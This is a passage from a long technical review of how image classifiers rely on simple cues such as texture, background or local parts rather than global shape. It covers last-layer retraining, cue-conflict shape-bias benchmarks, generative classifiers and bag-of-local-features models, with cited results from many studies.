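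3. The remaining 10% show only headlights. In the theory, these are too few to teach the cue, so the network memorizes them by their accidental details. It gets every training image right but only 90% of new cars.

A network with different starting weights is equally likely to learn headlights instead. An ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks, covers both cues unless every network learned the same one. With ten networks, the chance of that is 1 in 512. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a general version of this result for two-layer convolutional networks.

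They also prove that a single network can learn all the cues if it trains on the ensemble's confidences instead of the labels (distillation). A cat's eyes may look slightly like headlights, so the ensemble assigns "car" a little confidence in some cat photographs. A new network can reproduce those numbers only if it detects headlights. A single network therefore has the capacity for both cues, but training on the labels alone does not push it to learn the second.

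Tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, agree with the theory. Ten ResNet-34 networks that differed only in their random seeds averaged 71.66% accuracy, and their ensemble reached 76.85%. A single network distilled from the ensemble reached 73.74%. Maps of the image regions that influenced each network's answer also highlighted different parts of the same cars for different networks.

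These gains show that the networks' answers depend on partly different cues, but a network might encode headlights and still give them little weight. Another experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li suggests that hidden layers are highly redundant. They trained new networks on only an eighth of the channels from an intermediate layer of a trained ResNet. The average accuracy of individual networks fell from 76.1% to 69.2%, while the accuracy of an ensemble fell only from 79.6% to 78.2%. One trained network evidently computes many features that can support the same classification, although some may be general patterns that the new networks used to build their own cues.

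The multi-view theory doesn't explain Shah and colleagues' results. In their experiments, an ensemble still used only the simplest cue because every network in it relied on that cue. The theory also doesn't cover global structure. It allows each cue to appear anywhere in the image, so a car with its wheels on the roof would count as a normal car.

### Cues that remain readable

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested whether a network's hidden layers encode a cue that the network does not need. Each image showed one shape with one texture and one color. In some training sets, two of these properties always went together, so that every triangle was red, for example, and either property was enough to predict the label. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on these sets, then tried to decode both properties from the hidden layers with linear probes.

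One property was always much easier to read from the network than the other, with color easier than shape and shape easier than texture. The harder one usually remained partly readable, which contradicts the prediction that the network keeps no trace of it.

However, the trace may be left over from the network's random initial weights rather than learned. Hermann and Lampinen also probed untrained networks and could read color perfectly and the other properties well above chance. After AlexNet trained on images in which shape and color both gave the label, its last convolutional layer contained less readable information about shape than before training. The trained network favored color, which had also been easier to read before training.

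*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates two properties of a cue that affect such results. Predictivity is the share of training examples in which the cue points to the correct label. Availability is how easily a network can extract and use the cue. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) notes that availability is much harder to define, and that researchers have measured it by how well a probe reads the cue before training, by how coarse the pattern is, or by the length of the shortest program that could compute it.

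### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied larger networks and more realistic pictures. In one dataset, Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water, so the background predicts the correct label 95% of the time. In another dataset, CelebA, the task is to say whether a celebrity has blond hair. Only 1% of the pictures show blond men, so gender is also a useful cue.

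Average accuracy can hide a reliance on the background, because most birds match theirs. The researchers therefore measured accuracy separately for each combination of label and background and reported the lowest, called worst-group accuracy. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the unbalanced images.
2. Remove its last layer and freeze the rest, which turns each image x into a list of activations h(x).
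3. Take a small set of images that were not used for training, with equal numbers from every group.
4. Use this set to fit a new last layer:

P(waterbird | x) = σ( w · h(x) + b )

The function σ turns the score into a probability, and fitting adjusts only the weights w and the constant b. A penalty on the size of the weights sets many of them to zero.

Retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell by about four points on each, because background and gender help classify typical images. The new layer can only reweight activations that the network already computes, so information about the birds and the hair must have been present before retraining, but the original last layer had given it too little weight.

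The result on Waterbirds held when the researchers left all 240 mismatched images out of the original training set. The background then predicted every label, and worst-group accuracy was 31.9%, but retraining the last layer on balanced images raised it to 89.9%. In a similar experiment, a network that scored 38.4% on the usual test images reached 94% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain gray. They also trained networks to classify the background instead of the bird. When bird and background matched in every training image, these networks relied on the bird, and their worst-group accuracy was 36.1%, compared with 92.7% on backgrounds without birds.

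Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used last-layer retraining to compare ordinary training with group DRO, a method that minimizes the loss on the group where it is highest. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. After last-layer retraining, the figures were 91.1% and 90.0%. Group DRO had mostly changed how the network weighted its features rather than which features it encoded.

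Researchers had found that retraining the last layer could help even when the new images were not balanced by group. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, traced most of that benefit to the new images still being better balanced than the original ones, or to methods that balanced them indirectly. Retraining on images with the original imbalance brought no improvement. So the network already contains the features, but retraining needs balanced examples to identify which ones to rely on. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the procedure on medical images and found that retrained networks remained susceptible to misleading cues.

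Kirichenko and colleagues also retrained the last layer of an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 on pictures whose original textures they had removed. On cue-conflict images, the share of shape-based answers rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on such pictures gives a share of 81.4%. The last layer therefore accounts for some of the network's preference for texture, but most comes from earlier layers.

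None of these tasks requires much knowledge of global structure. Hair color is a local property, and plumage or bill shape may be enough to tell most waterbirds from landbirds. Retraining shows that a network can encode several cues but base its classifications mostly on one. This contradicts the claim that a network learns only what the task requires, but it doesn't show that the network has learned how a bird's parts fit together.

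### Information from earlier training

The Waterbirds and CelebA networks had already trained on ImageNet, so they may have learned about birds before they saw the planted backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by leaving out one stage of training or the other:

| Training before the last layer was refitted | Waterbirds, before → after | CelebA, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the dataset itself | 74.9% → 92.9% | 46.9% → 88.3% |
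| The dataset only | 6.9% → 53.9% | 39.8% → 85.0% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% after | 73.1% after |

On Waterbirds, nearly all the recovered information came from ImageNet. Without ImageNet pretraining, worst-group accuracy after retraining was barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that fewer than 5,000 images are too few to train a good network from scratch. Izmailov and colleagues reached 88.2% with a network trained on ImageNet but never on Waterbirds, and they warn against using Waterbirds as a main test of feature learning.

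Waterbirds therefore provides little evidence about whether a network learns to recognize birds when it could rely on the background instead. It provides more evidence about ordinary ImageNet classifiers, which evidently encode differences between birds that a new last layer can separate from the background. ImageNet labels many kinds of bird, so training on it rewards the network for learning such differences. CelebA is the better test of what a network learns when an easier cue is available, and there the network recovered most of the information without pretraining.

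Kirichenko and colleagues also repeated Shah and colleagues' experiment, using networks without pretraining and varying how often the upper digit matched the label. The lower half always matched the label and showed a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on the version of the experiment. When the upper digit matched 95% or 99% of the time, retraining the last layer let the network classify the lower half, even the vehicles, almost as accurately as a network trained on that half alone. A few training images with a mismatched digit were enough for the network to learn the harder cue.

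When the upper digit always predicted the label, worst-group accuracy before retraining was 0%, as Shah and colleagues' results would suggest. Retraining recovered the lower digits and the clothes with high accuracy, but not the vehicles. To check how much of this the networks had learned from the lower half, the researchers trained other networks on the upper digits alone and tested how well the lower half could be classified from their features. Accuracy was 92.5% for digits, 92.1% for clothes and 61.4% for vehicles. The original networks did clearly better only for digits, at 99%. For clothes and vehicles, features learned from the upper digits could account for everything that retraining recovered.

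The two sets of results are compatible. Shah and colleagues used a perfect cue, a much harder alternative and networks without relevant earlier training, and those networks learned little or nothing about the alternative. Changing any one of these conditions can make the harder cue readable. Natural photographs are usually closer to the 95% case than to the perfect one. For example, most ImageNet pictures of butterflies show flowers, but some do not.

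### Why a few exceptions matter

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyzed this difference mathematically. Each example is a list of d numbers, all 1 or −1, and the label is

y = −x₁x₂

In this exclusive-or (XOR) problem, the label is 1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, so neither predicts it alone. The third number, x₃, is a shortcut that equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples.

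They proved that a network with one hidden layer learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. The network then classifies most examples correctly with high confidence, so they contribute little to further learning, much as in the multi-view theory. If λ shrinks quickly enough as d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples that follow the shortcut and 0% on the exceptions, even with about as many training examples as the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut. If λ stays constant, preliminary evidence suggests that the network keeps the shortcut but eventually also learns XOR, in a separate group of units. That matches the pattern in the stacked images, although the proof covers only the case in which the exceptions become vanishingly rare.

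Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, reach a similar conclusion by treating learning as compression. The best model minimizes

cost of describing the model + cost of describing the labels, given the model

A rule based on the background is short, but each exception adds to the bits needed to encode the labels. If the background predicts the label correctly 95% of the time, the labels still take about 0.29 bits per image, so with enough images a longer rule about the bird gives a shorter total description. If the background is always right, the longer rule never shortens the total. Kasetty and colleagues found that networks trained on a partly synthetic dataset switched features in the order this theory predicts. More data does not always help, because it can also make a complicated but unreliable cue worth learning.

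How strongly a network prefers the simple cue also depends on the details of training. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) planted a telltale pixel in pictures of digits. Networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, favored the digit when the pixel was faint and the pixel when it was bright. In the bright case, Muon, an alternative method that learns features more evenly, did better. Using images that combine digits and photographs, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) shifted the preference toward either part by changing the function that each unit applies to its input, although with enough training the network came to rely mainly on the simple cue again. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) made a network learn the complex cue by training it repeatedly, each time preventing it from using the strongest directions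 in its earlier weights. The networks can therefore represent complex cues, but common training methods have a strong bias toward simple ones.

### Cues that depend on a combination

Most of the harder cues in these experiments are objects or local features, whereas global structure depends on how features combine. XOR is closer to global structure than a picture of a truck is, because neither XOR input is informative alone.

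Hermann and Lampinen trained a small network on lists of 32 zeros and ones. Half of each list contained an easy cue that a single linear layer could extract, and the other half contained an XOR cue that was right 90% of the time. The network preferred the easy cue even when it was right only 80% of the time. Probes could reliably read the XOR cue from the last hidden layer only when the network used that cue, and nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. Probes could still read individual inputs from the unused half with about 80% accuracy, so the network had kept information about those inputs but not about their combination.

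However, a feature that a network has learned may produce only a weak signal in the hidden layers. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) trained networks to compute several features at once and found that easy features often dominated the activations even after the networks had learned all of them. *Representation biases* (2025) reports that the gap between easy and hard features narrows if the network learns the hard one first. A method that compares overall patterns of activation can therefore miss a combination that the network computes.

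The XOR experiment used only 256 training examples and no images, so it doesn't show what happens on ImageNet. The car circuit in InceptionV1 shows that training on ImageNet can produce units sensitive to the arrangement of parts. But if networks trained on ImageNet have the same preference, they should learn the arrangement of parts least reliably for classes where a local feature such as fur or plumage is enough to identify nearly every image.

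## Tests that remove or swap shape, texture and color

Researchers can also find out which cues a classifier uses by changing only the test pictures. Some tests remove shape, texture or color and measure how far accuracy falls. Others combine the shape of one class with the texture of another and record which of the two classes the network names. Tests of this second kind produced the best-known result in favor of the few-features hypothesis, but researchers still dispute what that result measures.

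### Shape against texture

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made their cue-conflict images by combining pictures of objects with pictures of textures. They used 160 objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as "cat", "bottle" and "airplane", and 48 textures, three per category. For an animal, the texture was a patch of skin or fur. Manufactured objects often have no typical surface, so the researchers used pictures of many objects of the same kind, such as bottles, side by side. They kept only pictures that AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 all classified correctly.

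They combined the pictures by style transfer, which adjusts an image until the activations it produces in a trained network meet two conditions. The activations at each position must match those for the object picture, which preserves the layout. Statistics pooled over all positions, such as which channels tend to be active together, must match those for the texture picture. One resulting image has the outline of a cat and the wrinkled gray skin of an elephant, and ResNet-50 classified it as an Indian elephant with 63.9% confidence.

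The full set has 1,280 images, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category. In 80 of them both cues come from the same category, which leaves 1,200 with a conflict. Shape bias is the share of images classified by shape among those classified by either cue:

shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

Suppose a network classifies 180 of the 1,200 images by shape, 640 by texture, and the remaining 380 as something else. Its shape bias is 180 / (180 + 640), or 22%, because the score excludes the 380 images classified as something else.

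Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Their shape bias was 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. When the researchers told another group to ignore the shapes and click on the texture, the group still showed a substantial shape bias.

Geirhos and colleagues then tested whether the network's design was responsible. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result, which they called Stylized-ImageNet. Its shape bias was 81%. The design can evidently support classification by shape, so the preference for texture must come from the photographs. They ask: "If textures are sufficient, why should a CNN learn much else?" (A CNN is a convolutional neural network.)

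That question is almost exactly the few-features hypothesis, but the experiment measured only which cue the networks use. Probes have shown that AlexNet's hidden layers also encode the shapes in these images.

### Silhouettes, outlines and glass animals

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, used a simpler method to make images whose shape and texture conflicted. They filled each of 40 silhouettes with the surface of a different object, such as a teapot with golf-ball dimples or a camel with zebra stripes, and tested VGG-19 on them. The network's top label matched the shape for 5 of the 40 images, the texture for 4, and neither for the other 31. Its top three labels for an airplane with otter fur were "hatchet", "nail" and "hook".

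Five shape choices and four texture choices give a shape bias of 56%, far above the 17.2% that Geirhos and colleagues found for the similar VGG-16. Nine images are too few for a reliable percentage, and VGG-19 was choosing among 1,000 classes instead of 16. But the texture in these pictures covered only the object, and the background was plain. The networks' preference for texture was also weaker when Geirhos and colleagues ran a control with filled silhouettes. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper from Baker's group, nevertheless summarizes the 2018 experiment as showing that networks classify by texture when the cues conflict.

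VGG-19 gave the shape's label a higher probability than the texture's for 14 of 20 manufactured objects, but for only 3 of 20 animals. This may be because texture is a more reliable cue for animals than for manufactured objects. Sofas come in many fabrics, whereas a leopard's coat varies little and its outline changes as it moves.

Baker and colleagues also removed texture without replacing it with another class's. The table gives VGG-19's results. The correct class is in the top five if it was among the five classes to which the network gave the highest probabilities.

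| Test picture | Correct first answer | Correct answer in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of glass figurines | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Outline drawings | 0 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Black silhouettes on white | 12 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

People recognized all these objects easily. The network's failures could reflect unfamiliar pictures, since ImageNet contains few outline drawings and VGG-19 gave "envelope" as a possible label for many of the test drawings. Color also affected the result. When the silhouettes were red instead of black, the network's top five labels included a correct one for only 9 of 40, and its labels for a red cannon included "fire engine".

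The successes with black silhouettes are harder to dismiss. A black shape on white has no texture or internal detail, so the network must have used something about the contour. Baker and colleagues suspected that it used short stretches of contour rather than the whole outline. It had classified a bear drawn mostly with straight lines as "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch", which all have straight edges. To test their suspicion, they gave the edges of six correctly classified silhouettes a sawtooth pattern, which keeps the overall shape but changes every short stretch. People recognized these pictures easily, but VGG-19 could no longer classify them.

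Baker and colleagues conclude that such networks have some local shape information but "no access to global object shapes". That goes beyond the evidence because, as they point out, a network might capture shape but give other cues more weight. A sawtooth edge also adds strong fine detail that a network might respond to even if it had registered the outline.

### Objections to cue-conflict images

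Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make three objections to the way Geirhos and colleagues measured shape bias. One is that style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. A network that adds up evidence from every region will therefore accumulate more evidence for the texture's class, whether or not it is biased towards texture. VGG-19's results on the filled silhouettes are consistent with this.

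Another objection is that the "texture" contains local shapes. A clock texture, for example, is made up of many small clocks with dials and hands. A network that answers "clock" may have recognized a clock's parts, but the formula would still count the answer as a choice of texture. The colors also come from the texture picture.

The last objection is that participants answered by clicking on icons showing each category's silhouette, which may have encouraged them to match shapes when they were unsure. This could have raised the human score, but it is unlikely to explain a figure as high as 95.9%.

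The formula for shape bias also ignores images where the network names neither the shape nor the texture. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, note that a network can reach a high shape bias by naming the shape in a few images and answering nonsense for the rest. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) show that a network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that names them in 80% and 20%.

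Kim and colleagues also measured how recognizable the cues are. With all 1,000 ImageNet labels to choose from, convolutional networks named the shape in only 4% of cue-conflict images on average and the texture in 21%. When the researchers restricted the answers to the benchmark's own categories, the figures rose to 20% and 30%. Putting these averages into the formula gives a shape bias of 16% with all the labels and 40% with the restricted set, for the same networks and images. People also had trouble naming the texture. On a scale from 0 (chance agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), they agreed at only 0.29, compared with 0.73 for the shape.

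### Removing one cue at a time

A network's choice between conflicting cues does not reveal how much it needs each of them in an ordinary photograph. Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one cue at a time and divided the accuracy on the altered pictures by the accuracy on the originals. They used 800 photographs, 50 for each of 16 categories, and four alterations:

- To remove texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges.
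- To remove color, they converted the picture to shades of gray.
- To disrupt the overall shape, they cut the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. Each piece is about 75 pixels wide, large enough to contain a whole head or wheel.
- To disrupt local shape as well, they shuffled a 6 by 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide.

Twenty people took the same test. They saw each photograph in only one version, again for a fifth of a second, and chose from a list of category names instead of icons. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained.

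| | Texture removed | Color removed | Coarse shuffle | Fine shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 100% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 92% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 95% | 94% | 62% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a recent convolutional network | 93% | 97% | 95% | 65% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 92% | 98% | 93% | 64% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95% | 98% | 96% | 76% |

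A network that classified mainly by texture would lose most of its accuracy in the first column and little in the last. The basic ResNet-50 did the opposite. This is good evidence against the claim that ImageNet networks rely mostly on texture, although the basic ResNet-50 clearly needs texture more than people do.

ResNet-50 depends on local shapes, so the few-features hypothesis could still be true if those shapes are the features. The network kept 83% of its accuracy after the coarse shuffle, which moves an animal's head away from its body but leaves much of the head intact. It failed when the pieces became too small to contain such parts. A classifier that detects eyes, wheels and handles would behave this way and would also fit the 2015 paper's description of what networks learn.

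The columns are only roughly comparable because the alterations differ in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture and 80% of the shape in a sample of pictures, while the fine shuffle left all of the texture and only 18% of the shape. If the filter had removed texture as thoroughly as the shuffle removed shape, ResNet-50 might have lost far more than a fifth of its accuracy. Shuffling also creates straight seams that were not in the original photographs. The researchers acknowledge that they can only reduce a cue, not eliminate it, and that their alterations may add artifacts.

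The choice of photographs may also have favored the networks. Burgert and colleagues mostly picked the validation images that a pretrained ResNet-50 classified with the most confidence. These images probably show several telltale features clearly, so a network can use another when one is removed. Removing texture might reduce accuracy more on typical photographs.

When Burgert and colleagues trained the same network design on other kinds of images, it relied on different cues. Removing texture did the most harm with aerial and satellite images, where fields and housing estates differ mainly in their surface patterns. Color mattered most in several medical datasets. The preference for local shape therefore comes partly from training on everyday photographs.

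### Cleaner cues

In March 2026, Kim and colleagues released REFINED-BIAS, a replacement for the cue-conflict test. Its 6,000 images cover 20 classes, ten with a distinctive shape, such as "hourglass", and ten with a distinctive texture, such as "strawberry" or "brain coral". For each class, the researchers made pictures that isolate one cue as far as possible, and people checked every picture. Agreement between people was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, choosing from all 1,000 labels, named 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures.

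The score takes into account how close the network came to the right answer. If r_i is the position of the correct label in the network's ranking for picture i, then over N pictures

sensitivity = (1/N) Σ_i 1/r_i

Kim and colleagues measure a network's sensitivity to shape and to texture separately, based on how high it ranks the correct answer. A correct first answer contributes 1, a correct second answer ½, and a correct hundredth answer 0.01. They define texture preference as texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. They also report the sensitivities themselves, so readers can distinguish a network that recognizes neither cue from one that recognizes both.

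On this benchmark, ResNet-50's texture preference is 0.49, almost exactly even, compared with 0.77 on the older cue-conflict images. Much of the preference for texture therefore seems to depend on how Geirhos and colleagues made the older images.

The two benchmarks also give different results for robust classifiers. On cue-conflict images, training on adversarial perturbations appears to increase the preference for shape more than methods designed for that purpose do. On REFINED-BIAS, it has no significant effect on the preference and does not raise sensitivity to either cue. If the REFINED-BIAS result is correct, robust classifiers do not rely on shape more than ordinary ones do when classifying images, even though images synthesized from them show more recognizable objects.

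REFINED-BIAS cannot show whether networks use global structure, because Kim and colleagues count local parts as shape. They note that an iPod and a comic book have nearly the same outline but different details, so a network could recognize the iPod by its details alone. They also chose classes with one especially distinctive cue. A network that recognizes an hourglass by its shape might still recognize a fox by its fur.

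### How training changes the result

Changing how networks are trained changes which features they prefer, as we would expect if they use whichever features best separate the training classes. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) collected shape-bias scores for many networks on the original cue-conflict images. The table adds the Stylized-ImageNet result.

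| Network | Training | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 21% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet with random noise added | 57% |
| ResNet-50 | The same, with noise also added to the test images | 78% |
| ResNet-50 | Stylized-ImageNet | 81% |
| ViT-L, a large vision transformer | A larger version of ImageNet | 42% |
| ViT-22B, with 22 billion parameters | 4 billion images | 87% |
| CLIP | Pictures and captions | 57% or 80% |
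| People | | 96% |

Noise hides fine detail more than large outlines, so texture is less useful to a network trained on noisy images. But a higher shape bias does not always mean better recognition. When the test images also contained noise, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 21% to 78%, but its average accuracy on 17 sets of altered images fell from 56% to 43%.

CLIP has two scores because it classifies a picture by comparing it with short texts. With a single phrase, "A bad photo of a" followed by the category, its shape bias was 80%. Averaging over 80 phrases lowered the shape bias to 57% and raised accuracy on the altered pictures from 55% to 71%. The network that processes the pictures was the same both times, so CLIP evidently encodes both shape and texture, and the wording of the text affects which one determines the answer.

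Size and captions may not be necessary for a high shape bias. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on pictures that imitate the development of human sight. Newborns see blurred, pale images and cannot detect weak contrasts. Their sharpness of sight, color vision and contrast sensitivity improve over years, and the researchers converted measurements of each ability from birth to age 25 into a sequence of image filters. In one version, each pass through the training data stood for two months of life. The network saw heavily degraded pictures in early passes and nearly full-quality ones in later passes, and all the test pictures were sharp.

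The network had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0% after ordinary training on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million images in 565 categories. One version of the developmental regime raised shape bias to 70% and accuracy to 65.0%. A stronger version raised shape bias to 83% but lost about four points of accuracy, and the strongest raised shape bias to 90%. The regime also raised shape bias in eight other network designs, including vision transformers.

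Blur was a minor factor. On its own it gave a shape bias of 41%, compared with 73% for a filter that removes weak contrasts. Lu and colleagues explain that an object's main edges usually have high contrast, whereas much of its texture has low contrast, so removing weak contrasts leaves the outline. The network made fewer choices by shape when they applied the same filters in random order.

Lu and colleagues also used a test that depends more on overall shape, with 6,874 scenes in which the elements together form a larger figure that people recognize effortlessly. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the figure in 8.7% of the scenes, and the strongest developmental version did so in 36.2%. A ResNet-50 trained on style-transferred pictures reached only 14.3%, although such networks are among those with the highest shape bias. A high shape bias is therefore weak evidence that a network combines distant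 parts into a whole.

### Generative classifiers

Nguyen and colleagues suspected in 2015 that discriminative training was to blame for the fooling images. Image generators have to learn what whole objects look like, and they can also work as classifiers. A generative classifier estimates p(x|y), the probability of picture x given class y. If all classes are equally common, it then chooses

y* = argmax_y p(x|y)

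Jaini and colleagues applied this to three systems that generate pictures from text. Two of them, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. To classify a picture, the researchers added noise and had the model remove it once for each category, guided by text such as "A bad photo of a dog". The model's answer was the category whose reconstruction was closest to the original. The third system, Parti, builds a picture piece by piece and gives the probability directly.

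Imagen had a shape bias of 99%, Stable Diffusion 93% and Parti 92%, all within the range of scores for individual people. This appears to support the 2015 suggestion. However, the three systems differ from ordinary classifiers in size, training data and use of language, and Jaini and colleagues caution that they cannot attribute the difference in shape bias to a single factor.

Wolff and colleagues identified another difference, which is that Imagen receives its pictures at only 64 by 64 pixels, and shrinking a picture removes fine texture. They shrank or blurred the test images for OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP that does not generate pictures. Its shape bias started at 60% and rose steadily with the amount of blur, enough to account for Imagen's advantage. Blurring also brought OpenCLIP's mistakes closer to people's than Imagen's were. The network had not changed, so its shape bias depended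 partly on how much texture the test images still contained.

This explanation does not easily extend to the other two generators, which scored above 90% even though they received pictures larger than the originals (512 by 512 pixels for Stable Diffusion and 256 by 256 for Parti). Stable Diffusion compresses each picture before processing it, which may remove some texture, and noise may hide more. Parti is not a diffusion model, so noise cannot explain its score.

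A fairer test would change only the training objective. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, did this with joint energy-based models, which use the output activations of one network for two purposes. The softmax of the activations a_i gives p(y|x), as in any classifier. Their overall level gives the probability of the picture:

p(x) = Σ_i exp(a_i) / Z

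Z is a constant that makes the probabilities of all possible pictures add up to 1. Lowering every activation by the same amount reduces p(x) but leaves the softmax confidences unchanged. If a malformed fox lowered each activation by 5, p(x) would fall by a factor of about 148.

The researchers trained 11 networks of the same design on the same data. Apart from a factor that keeps the two terms at a similar scale, each network maximized

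(1 − α) log p(y|x) + α log p(x)

with α between 0, for purely discriminative training, and 1, for purely generative training. Shape bias rose steadily with α and came close to 70% in the best mixed networks, well above AlexNet and ResNet-50. Chang Ortega and colleagues suggest that local texture is often enough to predict a label, but that a network can give high probability to realistic pictures only if it registers how they hang together.

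They supported this by changing cue-conflict images in small steps toward pictures to which each network assigned a higher probability. The changes weakened texture, preserved shape, and raised the shape bias of networks with α of 0.3 or more. They had almost no effect in the purely discriminative network.

This is the best evidence that discriminative training contributes to the neglect of shape, because network size, data and image resolution were the same throughout. However, it relies on the disputed cue-conflict images, and a shape bias of 70% can come from local shapes. Purely generative training does not solve the problem, because the network never learns to assign labels. A mixture of discriminative and generative training did best on all six of the researchers' comparisons with people.

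Generative training can also reduce reliance on backgrounds. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained diffusion models and ordinary ResNets from scratch on Waterbirds, a dataset whose backgrounds usually match the type of bird. Worst-group accuracy was 32.2% with ordinary training and 79.4% with the generative classifier. On CelebA, the figures were 50.5% and 69.4%. Li and colleagues argue that a generative model has to account for the bird even when the background is enough to predict the label. The two kinds of classifier had different designs, so the training objective may not explain the whole gap.

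*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) compared classifiers based on Stable Diffusion, a large image generator, with an OpenCLIP model that used the same text encoder. The diffusion classifiers were better at matching attributes to the right objects, but they depended more on the background and on shortcuts involving the size and order of objects.

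## Tests of whether the arrangement of parts matters

The 2015 argument about global structure relied on AlexNet being more confident about pictures with repeated parts, but extra parts also add evidence for a class. A better test keeps every part of an object and changes only where the parts are. If the network's answer doesn't change, that shows only that the network isn't using the arrangement for that picture. But if the network can distinguish two objects made of the same parts in different arrangements, it must encode and use arrangement, and the few-features hypothesis is false for that network.

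### A classifier that ignores arrangement

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network that cannot use the arrangement of parts and measured how well it classifies photographs. They made this network, BagNet, by replacing most of the 3 by 3 filters in a ResNet-50 with 1 by 1 filters, so that each unit in the last convolutional layer receives information from only a small square of the picture. They trained versions with squares 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide, on pictures 224 pixels wide.

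BagNet computes the evidence for each class from each square separately and then takes the average:

a_i(x) = (1/N) Σ_p e_i(x_p)

Here x_p is the square at position p, e_i(x_p) is the evidence for class i in that square alone, and N is the number of squares. An average doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so rearranging the squares wouldn't change the answer. The name comes from older "bag of features" methods, which counted local features without recording where they were.

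With 17-pixel squares, BagNet had the right class among its top five answers for 80.5% of ImageNet photographs, about the same as AlexNet. With 33-pixel squares it reached 87.6%, close to GoogLeNet's 88.9%. The best of the older methods had reached about 75%.

Because each square contributes separately, Brendel and Bethge could see which squares gave the most evidence for a class. For the tench, a large fish, these often showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. The model recognized flamingos by their beaks and book jackets by their printed text, which led it to confuse book jackets with T-shirts and websites. The exact amount of evidence in each square hardly mattered. When the researchers instead counted the squares whose evidence passed a threshold, top-five accuracy fell by only three or four points at the best thresholds.

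A classifier like this would also respond to repetition, as AlexNet did in the fooling images. Brendel and Bethge point out that, for a BagNet, an image of five loose wheels is stronger evidence of a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

### How similar are ordinary networks to BagNet?

Brendel and Bethge found that the class scores of BagNet's 33-pixel version correlated at 0.88 with those of VGG-16, an ordinary classifier, compared with 0.70 for the 9-pixel version. Most classes that were hard for the 33-pixel version were also hard for ordinary networks. These similarities are weak evidence that the networks use the same method, since they all learned from the same photographs and labels, and a small or half-hidden object is hard to recognize by any method.

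In a more informative test, the researchers covered the 100 small squares that mattered most to the 17-pixel BagNet, together about an eighth of the picture. VGG-16's average confidence in its original answer fell to 15%, and ResNet-50's to 26%. For every network they tested, this lowered confidence more than covering the squares picked by four standard methods, even though those methods used the network's internals. So ordinary networks depend heavily on the same local details as BagNet.

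Another test measured whether distant parts of a picture affect each other's contribution. If δ_i is the change made by covering square i, then for a BagNet and well-separated squares

a(x) − a(x + Σ_i δ_i) = Σ_i [ a(x) − a(x + δ_i) ]

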